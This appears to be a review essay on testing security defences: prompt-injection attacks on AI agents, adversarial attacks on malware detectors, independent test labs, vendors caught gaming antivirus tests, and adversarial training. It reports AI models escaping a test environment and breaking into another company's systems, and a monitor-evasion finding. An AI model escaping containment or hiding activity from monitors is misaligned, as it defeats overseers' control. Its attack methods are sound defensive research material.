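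A long run of failures means more when the same attacker has succeeded elsewhere. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently defended systems with an attacking program that learned from each response as it tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary application code held. It checked each reply before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but the rule doesn't strictly apply because the program built new attacks out of old ones. A better reason to trust the result is that the same program had broken the other defences, so it could evidently find weaknesses, at least of the kinds those defences had.

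### The dispute over gradients

Another criticism is that developers simulate the wrong attacker. Much research assumes an attacker with white-box access who computes gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would raise or lower the model's score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. Two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, had led well-known studies of attacks on malware detectors, so they were partly criticising their own field.

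Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small number of the rest closely and found decades-old tricks. Bullwinkel and colleagues put that number at 100 and mention cropping, masking and stretching logos among the tricks.

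This evidence comes from a sample of uncertain cases, so it would miss a page that an attacker had refined until the detector confidently passed it. It is also hard to tell from a finished web page how someone made it. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

The critics make a stronger case about the effort an attack takes. They looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Counting only queries would leave out the time people spent thinking, which may be the larger part of the effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning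 at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

If this criticism is right, a malware team could spend months hardening its model against gradient attacks and still miss the malware criminals actually send. Microsoft's experience gives the criticism some support. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited Apruzzese for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

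A 2024 reply, *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients*, concerns the most capable attackers. Some have large budgets and the help of university researchers, and they study or steal the products that defend their targets. With a stolen model, or a similar public one, they can work out an evasion in private. The reply agrees that a learned detector is only one layer of a defence, but an attacker who already works to evade the other layers has good reason to evade this one too.

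The reply cites threat intelligence but describes no incident in which a criminal or state group computed a gradient, and its worked examples come from security researchers. In one of its cases, which fits the opposite view, criminals broke into machine-learning platforms where they could have stolen models or poisoned data, but they mostly used the computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Both sides could be right about different attackers. Most people who send phishing pages probably don't need gradient-based attacks, and a public incident database is unlikely to record spies who take care to stay hidden. A developer has to decide which attackers the detector is meant to stop, and a vendor whose customers include both banks and small shops may need to simulate both kinds.

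Gradients now matter less for attacks on language-model safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, such as the search program that produced the results above. An attacker can adapt to a defence without seeing inside the model. In the separate study of Gmail's Magika, Nasr and colleagues considered an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is much the same procedure as the search program's but with less guidance.

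### The developers' answer

Developers can answer that these failures are a reason to attack one's own defence properly. Carlini and colleagues say that once authors have finished a defence, they should switch sides completely and try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. Nicholas Carlini, one of the sharpest critics of self-attack, had therefore helped explain how to do it before he co-wrote both of the studies that broke other people's defences.

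They call robustness a "negative goal" because the developer would have to show that no attack works, which no finite set of experiments can do. The most a developer can do is search hard for a working attack and not find one. For that failure to count as evidence, the developer must first describe the attacker, as Biggio and colleagues also ask, and must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The attacks must suit the particular defence and differ from one another, and at least some must be attacks the developer did not use in training.

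Several of their recommendations are ways of checking the attack itself:

- The attack should succeed against the same model without the defence, and against a version that the tester has broken on purpose.
- It should succeed more often when the attacker may make larger changes, and always succeed once the changes are large enough.
- An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who sees only the model's answers.
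- Doubling the length of the search should not raise the success rate.

If an attack fails one of these checks, the developer should suspect the attack before crediting the defence. The 150-query test of Gemini 4 Argon would presumably have failed the last check, since a longer search found many more successful injections. The checks were written for image classifiers, and some need adjusting for other detectors. A malware tester, for instance, can't allow unlimited changes to a file, because at some point it stops being malware.

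Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item on it. The 2020 results support this warning, because nearly all authors were by then running adaptive attacks, as the critics had asked, and all 13 defences still failed. Meeting the standard takes effort and imagination, which an outsider can't easily verify from a published success rate.

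Some developers now test their own systems this way. *RATION* (2026) tests its access-control system for AI agents against a simulated attacker that was told how the system worked. The attacker could study the result of each attempt for up to 200 runs per task, and the paper analyses the attacks that got through. Google DeepMind also published the 94.6% success rate of its best new attack on Gemini 2.5. A high success rate like this is more believable than a zero, because a weak or broken attack could not have produced it.

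Nasr and colleagues also tell researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, since the people who designed a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They ask researchers to release the code and make the defence easy for others to attack.

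## The case for independent testers, and its weaknesses

Customers and regulators have only the developer's word for how hard it attacked its own detector, and many of them would rather hear from someone outside the company. Antivirus companies and the laboratories that test their products have argued for years about how independent those laboratories are, and AI companies are now having much the same argument about their own testers.

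### What an outsider can add

Outsiders may think of attacks that never occurred to the people who designed the defence. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, repeat complaints that in-house AI red-teamers know too much about what they are testing, use the developer's own categories of harm, and are too similar to one another. They propose inviting the public instead. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise, run with NIST and open to any adult living in the United States. Participants attacked three language models, for example by trying to get harmful advice about food out of a meal planner. Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the results with an in-house team's work on the same models, so it is unclear whether the larger and more varied group found more.

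Independent testers also have less at stake in the release date. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had a boss who hinted that the blue team ought to win. That boss would have found it harder to pressure a laboratory that reports on twenty companies.

A developer can hardly offer buyers a comparison between its product and a competitor's. Kaspersky's network caught about 60% of malware in one test and CrowdStrike's detector caught 90% in another, but the two companies used different files and thresholds, so a buyer can't tell from the figures which is better. Someone has to run both products on the same files. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* argues for independent testing from the buyer's side, since a security product can be a black box to the people paying for it.

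AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, says that independent tests help developers spot problems their internal testing might miss. Its members include companies that sell tests, so it has an interest in making this claim.

### Four kinds of independence

A tester can be independent of a developer in some ways and not in others. It helps to ask four separate questions:

- Choice: who decides which attacks to try?
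- Money: who pays the tester, and does the payment depend on the result?
- Access: can the tester reach the system without the developer's permission, and how deeply?
- Publication: can the tester publish a bad result if the developer objects?

The table gives typical answers for five kinds of tester. Individual contracts and laws differ.

| Tester | Choice | Money | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
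| In-house red team | Developer's staff | Developer | Full, if managers allow it | Developer decides |
| Hired firm | Firm, within an agreed scope | Developer | As deep as the contract allows | Contract decides, often in the developer's favour |
| Bug bounty | Finder, within the developer's rules | Developer, for reports it accepts | Whatever the public can use | Developer's disclosure rules |
| Public test laboratory | Laboratory | Often the vendors it tests | Any product on sale | Laboratory, after disputes and withdrawals |
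| Government institute | Institute | Taxpayers | Needs the developer's consent, unless a law compels it | Institute, within agreed or legal limits |

None of the five is independent in every column. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report, but the developer decides which flaws count. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts only three in its bounty programme. Government money doesn't guarantee access either. Kennedy and colleagues describe a second exercise, in October 2024, with an unnamed US government partner. The companies whose models the red teamers attacked had applied to take part, so a company that expected embarrassing results could have chosen not to apply.

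The in-house team has the best access to the detector but is the worst at publishing results. A laboratory is nearly the opposite, because it can buy a product like any other customer but sees only what a customer sees.

### How an antivirus laboratory works

AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) describes how one laboratory tests products for Windows every other month. Its system collects links to suspicious files from public feeds and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks). It runs each file for nine minutes on an unprotected computer and keeps the file only if more than 100 rules about its behaviour suggest that it is harmful. Computers with different products then download the file at the same time. If a product lets the file run, the system waits another nine minutes and searches the logs for signs of infection.

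This is a better check on working malware than Anderson and colleagues' ten files, and every product faces the same samples. But criminals have already released these samples, and nobody alters them to get past a particular product. The attack is therefore static in the sense used earlier, even though the files are new. A product could block every sample and still miss malware from an attacker who has studied that product for a week. The plan's scoring section also covers only the malware blocked and the time taken, not false alarms. A buyer would want that figure too, given the earlier base-rate arithmetic.

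AVLab gets part of its money from vendors. It charges nothing to include a product once, but a vendor that wants to take part continuously pays a fee. In return, the vendor gets detailed data, help with its errors and the right to use AVLab's certificates in its marketing. A laboratory paid this way probably earns more from vendors who like their results, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that AVLab has skewed a score.

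The handling of bad results worries me less than it might, because AVLab publishes its rules, but the rules are generous to vendors.

After a test ends, a vendor sees initial data on its product and can then opt out if it gives a reason. If the vendor and the tester disagree about a missed sample, they can agree to drop the sample, withhold the product's results or publish them without its name.

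A small change in score can decide whether a product is certified. In 2026 AVLab raised the score required for its top certificate from 99% to 99.6%. In a hypothetical test of 600 samples, a product that missed three of them would score 99.5% and fall short. If the vendor successfully disputed one of those three, the product would have missed two of 599, and its score of 99.67% would earn the certificate. Some disputes are justified, because laboratories do make mistakes. But a vendor has no reason to dispute a sample that its product caught, so corrections will tend to push scores up.

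### The industry's rules for testing

AVLab follows a standard from AMTSO, whose board members come from testers and vendors. Version 1.2 is the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), which version 1.3 has since replaced. Under version 1.2, a tester must give vendors at least five business days' notice, publish a plan and treat all products equally, whoever commissioned the test. Showing samples in advance to only some vendors counts as unfair. A vendor may ask to have its product left out, but the tester can refuse unless the plan offers an opt-out.

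Vendors that choose to become formal participants can check how the tester has configured their product and comment publicly on the results, at no extra charge. In return, they must disclose conflicts of interest, any feature they know prevents accurate testing, and any "golden sample", a version built to do well in tests and never shipped to ordinary customers. No vendor may tune its product to a known test environment.

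Testers may charge entry fees, and may let only paying clients preview results and dispute them, so a vendor that pays can have more chances to correct its score. AMTSO says the standard covers the fairness of the process and does not assure accurate results. Of the 15 people listed as the standard's working group, ten worked for companies that sell security products and two for test laboratories. The vendors know a lot about how tests go wrong, but they were also helping to write the rules for testing their own products.

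Advance notice of a test lets a vendor point out that the tester has switched off much of its product, but it also gives a dishonest vendor time to prepare. Reviewers who examined one disputed test for AMTSO found that the tester had failed to notify every vendor properly, and they thought the report would have been more accurate under the draft standard.

### Vendors who tuned for tests

In 2015 three laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, caught the Chinese company Qihoo 360 submitting a golden sample. According to iTnews' *Chinese security vendor caught cheating in AV test*, the version it sent them used BitDefender's detection engine, with Qihoo's own engine switched off. Customers in its main markets got a version with Qihoo's engine on and BitDefender's off by default. BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015) reports that the laboratories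 revoked the product's awards for that year.

Qihoo then accused two rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of similar conduct. AV-Comparatives found markers with the names of test laboratories in the products these companies had submitted. When the testers renamed their tools, the performance of Tencent's product fell sharply, according to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. Tencent also lost its 2015 awards. Investigators were still looking into Baidu when The Register (2015) covered the story.

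These vendors had made a fixed test measure the wrong thing, much as a detector can learn to recognise an editing tool instead of malware. The remedies are also similar. A laboratory can buy the product in a shop, change the test's tools and file names without warning, and check whether the score drops.

### Vendors who left a test

Since 2019, the American non-profit MITRE has imitated real attackers, such as a ransomware gang, to test products that watch company computers for break-ins. It publishes the results but says it does not rank the vendors. Participation is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round, and none of the three is on the list of participants.

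The three gave nearly the same reason. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to focus on customer work, Palo Alto Networks was refocusing its engineering and testing resources, and Microsoft wanted to put its resources into security and new products. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that taking part takes a lot of staff time. He also told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE makes the test harder every year and may have overdone it, and that it had let a yearly forum with vendors lapse. A manager at another vendor said MITRE had added to the difficulty by starting to record the number of alerts in 2024 and adding cloud systems in 2025.

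None of this shows that the companies feared a bad result. Palo Alto Networks had reported 100% detection in each of the previous two rounds, though a company with a perfect score has little to gain from a harder test. Participation has also fallen by far more than these three companies. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Some people in the industry thought the test had lost its value anyway. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called it "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily to win publicity. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor advertising a score of 100% has probably shown only the flattering parts, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a contest. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes similar concerns that AI red teaming is sometimes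 done more for show than for protection.

For 2026, MITRE promised more dialogue with vendors, and Clancy planned to bring back the forum. That may persuade some vendors to return, but it would also give them more say over the test. MITRE has to keep vendors willing because its format depends on their taking part, whereas an antivirus laboratory can test a product even if its maker objects.

### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

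Many people who find a weakness in an AI system chose their own attack, were not paid, and have no arrangement with the developer. They still need somewhere to report what they found. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

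The differences matter because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others. A researcher who wants to tell them all may have to work out which forms apply and fill in each one. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that some of these channels existed, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead. Developers need to know the exact model, its version and how the reporter reached it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

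Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a shared form for reporting flaws. It has six required fields, with further questions only where they apply, and one report can go to several developers and databases at once. This should save testers and developers effort, but the developer still decides whether to fix the flaw. A flaw report also describes only an attack that worked, so a buyer can't learn from it how many others the safeguard stopped.

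### Going inside the company

Most third-party testers of AI models have worked through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies. This lets them look for jailbreaks, but it doesn't show them which traffic a company monitors or whether anyone acts on the alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers work inside the developer's offices, with access like that of its own risk-assessment staff.

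In March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found, among other things, that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitor. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the argument for giving independent testers deeper access.

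Access is still limited when the developer controls it, and three weeks is not long. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The investigators spent six days on site, up from the planned two. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

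Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that testers be present continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Other industries already have similar arrangements. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded testers, and the head of Anthropic has also promised ongoing access.

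Testers who share an office with the developer's staff for a year may come to see things as the staff do. Rotating the testers reduces this risk but loses what they have learned about the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the testers' colleagues outside the company review the findings, and that testers wait for a set period before taking a job with the developer. They oppose any payment that depends on the result. Few people are qualified, so strict rules could leave nobody to do the work.

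### Consent and redaction

A developer that promises to host testers still decides when they come. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may agree more readily to a one-off assessment when it expects good results. Some agreements could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, so the public would learn only that an assessment took place. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers should then treat the published assessments as a favourable sample, as they would antivirus results after some vendors had opted out.

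Redaction is harder to judge because it is sometimes justified. A report that explains how to evade a monitor could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would require the tester to say whether a removal affects the conclusions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and, according to Charnock and colleagues, let it publish without the companies' approval. This arrangement leaves the tester free to state an unwelcome conclusion, but if the supporting evidence must be redacted, readers have to trust that conclusion without being able to check it.

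### What companies and laws require

By 2025, few AI companies had committed to outside testing of their safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both left it to their own discretion. All 12 scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with what outside testers report. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more than its policy requires, though it can also stop doing so.

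Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well their safeguards work. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements on these frameworks. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers, and the audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

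A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its framework, without attacking the classifier. An auditor could therefore confirm full compliance even if the safeguard described in the framework let through half of all jailbreaks. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's own policy explicitly limited its outside reviews to procedure. Under SB 315, the developer also hires the auditor, so the audit the law requires is not financially independent.

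The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a test. Its appendix on evaluations requires companies that sign the code to have qualified independent evaluators examine their models. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### Which weaknesses an internal team avoids

An in-house red team has deep access to the system it tests. It can read a detector's scores, retrain the detector and attack the whole system around it, as OpenAI's automated attacker did when it read the browser agent's reasoning. It can also change its attacks after every repair, so it doesn't need a fixed test set, though many teams use one for convenience.

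An in-house team can avoid short engagements because it can keep testing from month to month. But several of Ren and colleagues' interviewees started testing just before release, which gave them no more time than an outside tester would have had. The team needs consent from its managers rather than from an outside party, and the managers may be less willing to give it when a launch is close.

An in-house team can show every successful attack, unredacted, to the engineers who have to repair the detector. People outside the company see only what it chooses to publish, and Abnormal published no figures for its email filters.

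Embedded testers could make an internal team's work more useful to the public by checking it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that these testers read the developer's test records, where they may find that the attacks were weak or missed part of the system. They could check how long the red team searched, which attacks it tried and what it did when they failed, then publish a judgement on whether a low attack success rate deserves any confidence. This would take far less time than repeating the search, but the developer would still have to hand over complete records.

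## Does training on one's own attacks stop other attacks, and at what cost?

In most studies that tested models against attacks from outside their training source, training on known attacks protected a model against others that change an input in similar ways, but against few others. It also usually reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Anderson and colleagues' earlier test of a retrained malware detector could not show whether the protection extends to other attacks, because the same attacker and editing tool produced both the training files and the test files.

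### A stronger attacker and a weaker repair

*PIPETTE* tests an assumption behind much purple teaming, that an attacker that succeeds more often gives the defender better training data. The researchers compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both language models trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each attacked two small open models working as agents, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

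PISmith was much more successful than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 4,282. On Llama-8B, their success rates were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained copies of each agent on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the agent learned to take the same actions with the injection present as it had taken without it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempted the tasks and received a reward of 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

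They tested the repaired agents on 40 pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in training. One was static, and the other two revised their injections over up to 250 attempts. The table shows the highest of the three success rates for each agent. The last column gives results for a third attacker, which the researchers built themselves.

| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | Third attacker's injections |
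| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings, and much worse in the first. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith had broken twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but this gave the defender no clear benefit.

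The researchers attribute this to PISmith finding a few strategies and applying them to many tasks. An attacker that earns the same reward for every success gains little by looking for a second strategy once the first one works. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its variety incentives by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, may learn to ignore only that trick.

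### Paying the attacker for new strategies

The third attacker earns an extra reward for successful injections that known strategies don't explain. To calculate it, the system keeps a dictionary of strategies:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A second model turns each description into a vector x, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
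3. An algorithm finds 32 basic strategies, also vectors, such that a weighted sum of a few of them comes close to each description.
4. For a new injection, the system picks the five strategies that best reconstruct its description. Another language model then grades, from 1 to 5, how fully they explain the injection.

If dₖ is the k-th strategy and γₖⱼ is its weight in description j, the third step amounts to

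minimise ½ Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Σₖ γₖⱼdₖ‖² + α Σ |γₖⱼ|

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises the use of many strategies at once, and α sets the balance between them. Rescaling the grade to run from 0 to 1 gives a score E, and the extra reward is

coverage reward = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A working injection with a grade of 5 adds nothing new, so E is 1 and the coverage reward is 0. With a grade of 2, E is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing however original it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

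The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new strategy stops earning reward soon after the attacker finds it. Old strategies stay in the dictionary, which prevents the attacker from returning to them for reward.

This attacker succeeded on 70.54% of the training pairs with Qwen3-4B and 41.07% with Llama-8B, more than either of the other two attackers. Training on the attacks it collected also produced the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table. The complete method in *PIPETTE* adds a different way of training the agent. On two larger open models, under the stronger of the two adaptive searches, the complete method cut the attack success rate from 70% to 5% (Qwen3.6-27B) and from 92.5% to 10% (GPT-OSS-20B).

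### How much 40 cases can show

In the first row of the table, 47.5% is 19 cases out of 40 and 27.5% is 11. If these came from separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. But the researchers used the same 40 cases for both agents, and the totals don't show how many cases switched each way, as with Anderson and colleagues' eight files.

The other gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer are tiny. On Llama-8B, PISmith's collection did worse by one case in one setting and by two in another, and it did better by one case in the remaining setting. The finding that more successful attacks can make worse training data therefore depends mostly on a single comparison. There is better support for the more modest conclusion that doubling the share of tasks broken did not bring an obvious improvement.

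The 40 cases also overlap, covering only 17 attacker goals. From the cases in which a static attack had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, the researchers chose ten in each of AgentDojo's four task suites. The ten Slack cases share one goal, so an agent that learned to refuse that goal would gain all ten.

The advantage of the third attacker looks more solid, because it appears in all four settings. In total, 15 attacks succeeded after training on its injections, compared with 33 after training on RL-Hammer's and 43 after training on PISmith's. But this attacker differed from the other two in more than its reward. It worked on 12 task pairs per training step while they worked on four, so over 250 steps it drew 3,000 pairs and they drew 1,000 each. A wider range of tasks could have made its injections more varied without any dictionary. It also collected the most injections. Running the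 same attacker without the coverage reward would separate these explanations, but the paper's tests of individual components cover only the agent's training.

The researchers measured variety more directly by checking how well each attacker's strategies explained the unseen static attack. On Qwen3-4B, the score E levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for the third attacker. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two dictionaries. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has compared the grader's judgements with people's, and the third attacker had been rewarded using the same kind of grade. *PIPETTE* does not name narrow coverage as the sole cause.

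The final tests were also fairly weak. A small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks without any information about the defence. Its attacks succeeded in only 17.5% of cases even against the undefended Llama-8B, and in 12.5% against a Llama-8B version of MetaSecAlign. In a different test, Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers ran only one round of attack and repair, and did not train a new attacker against the repaired agents, so the objection that Mal-D2GAN raised for malware could still apply despite the low final success rates.

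This study also tested agents, which have to ignore an injection and carry on with the user's task, whereas a detector only has to produce a score. The results therefore don't establish that variety helps detectors, which would have to be tested directly.

### Variety in malware attacks

McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android malware detectors using two kinds of attacker, both with access to the detector's internals. One was the learned attacker described earlier. The other was a greedy attacker, which always added whichever piece of harmless code looked best at that moment and so kept returning to a small set of changes. After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, they tested every detector against both attackers.

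| Detectors hardened against | Greedy attacker's success | Learned attacker's success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy attacker | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Learned attacker | 16.3% | 9.9% |

On average, training on the learned attacker's apps protected against both attackers, while training on the greedy attacker's apps left detectors very vulnerable to the learned attacker. Some cases were more extreme. One hardened random forest let through 7.8% of the greedy attacker's apps, so a developer who tested with only that attacker would have thought the detector almost finished, but it let through 77.4% of the learned attacker's apps.

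The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of apps the learned attacker tried while learning. *PIPETTE* gives the same explanation, but this study used real detectors and much larger samples. However, the learned attacker was also the stronger of the two, which may explain part of the difference.

Training on many combinations of known changes gave little protection against new ones. Even detectors hardened against the learned attacker let through 91.3% of its apps once it could use changes missing from training, and detectors hardened against the greedy attacker let through 96.1%.

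### Altered features and altered files

Making working malware for training is slow, so developers would like to train on altered lists of features instead. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this faster training protects against real attacks. For Windows malware, an attack on features took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which edits the file and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works, took 45 seconds.

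They repeated the test on two other problems. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack changed features freely, while the realistic one kept them consistent with each other. For text, the unrealistic attack replaced letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. The table shows how often each detector was still right under the realistic attack.

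| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic (one of three datasets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For malware, training on the low-compute attack improved the detector by about half a percentage point. Training on two other feature attacks, one of which followed known rules for valid files, made it very slightly worse. Using four times as many altered examples made no difference.

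Dyrmishi and colleagues then used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the attacks changed the features. It is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For botnets the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware it was 0.39, and AIMED also moved the files much further in feature space. A fake attack can therefore be useful for training if it changes the features in the same direction as real attacks.

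Two details make the malware result less clear-cut. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so the researchers used a separate neural network to compute the low-compute attack, which may explain some of that attack's failure. AIMED also produced both the training files and the test files behind the 95.24%, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to AIMED, much as Anderson and colleagues' detector may have learned patterns specific to LIEF.

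*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* also finds that retraining Android detectors on altered apps strengthens them against altered apps, but retraining on altered features does not. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a Windows detector that adapts to new malware every month. Training on altered features cut the success rate of feature attacks from 100% to 3.2% but gave no protection against altered files. Training on altered files cut the success rate of the file attack from 13% to 5.1% but left the detector fully vulnerable to feature attacks. That vulnerability matters less because an attacker still has to turn the altered features into a file.

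### Attacks on a program's bytes

The best evidence for partial transfer comes from *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues. Their detector reads a program's raw bytes, so it has no separate list of features to alter. They used three attacks. The first moves blocks of instructions and fills the gaps with code that does nothing, the second replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third adds bytes at the end of the file.

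Training on an attack worked well against that same attack. In the best cases, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5% for moved blocks, from 26% to 6% for replaced instructions and from 84% to 30% for added bytes. Training on moved blocks also reduced the success rate of added bytes, from 84% to about 65%. That makes sense because both attacks insert runs of bytes chosen to lower the score. Replacing instructions inserts no such runs, and training on it did little against the other two attacks.

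Training on all three attacks at once left success rates between 13% and 21%. Lucas and colleagues then tested this detector on a mixture of other changes, such as renaming and adding sections. It caught 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original detector. The test used 100 malicious programs, and some of the changes occasionally break a file, which would make both detectors look worse than they are.

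Their most surprising result, which complicates the finding about realistic files, was that training on broken programs lowered the success of all three real attacks by 16 to 36 percentage points. They made these files by changing the bytes that mattered most to the detector, without ensuring that the program still ran. The real attacks also used bytes chosen for their large effect on the score. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes training on such broken files as faster but far less effective.

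At the original speed of the instruction-replacing attack, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years, so the researchers sped up the code, stopped each attack early and spread the work over 13 servers. Training then took between one and ten days. Detectors trained on attacks that ran for at most ten steps still resisted attacks that ran for 200. Choosing the changes at random, another possible shortcut, was much less effective. Training on randomly moved blocks reduced the block-moving attack's success rate only to 78%, compared with 13% when the training attack chose its moves to fool the detector.

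### What the training costs

Lucas and colleagues reset the threshold of each retrained detector to keep false positives at 0.1%, so any loss of accuracy on unaltered files appears as a lower true positive rate. The original detector caught 96.1% of unaltered malware. It caught 94.8% after training on moved blocks, 91.2% after training on all three attacks, and about 86% after training on the broken files. Training on larger amounts of added bytes reduced the rate to 17%. It also made that attack more successful, because the threshold had to rise so far to avoid false alarms.

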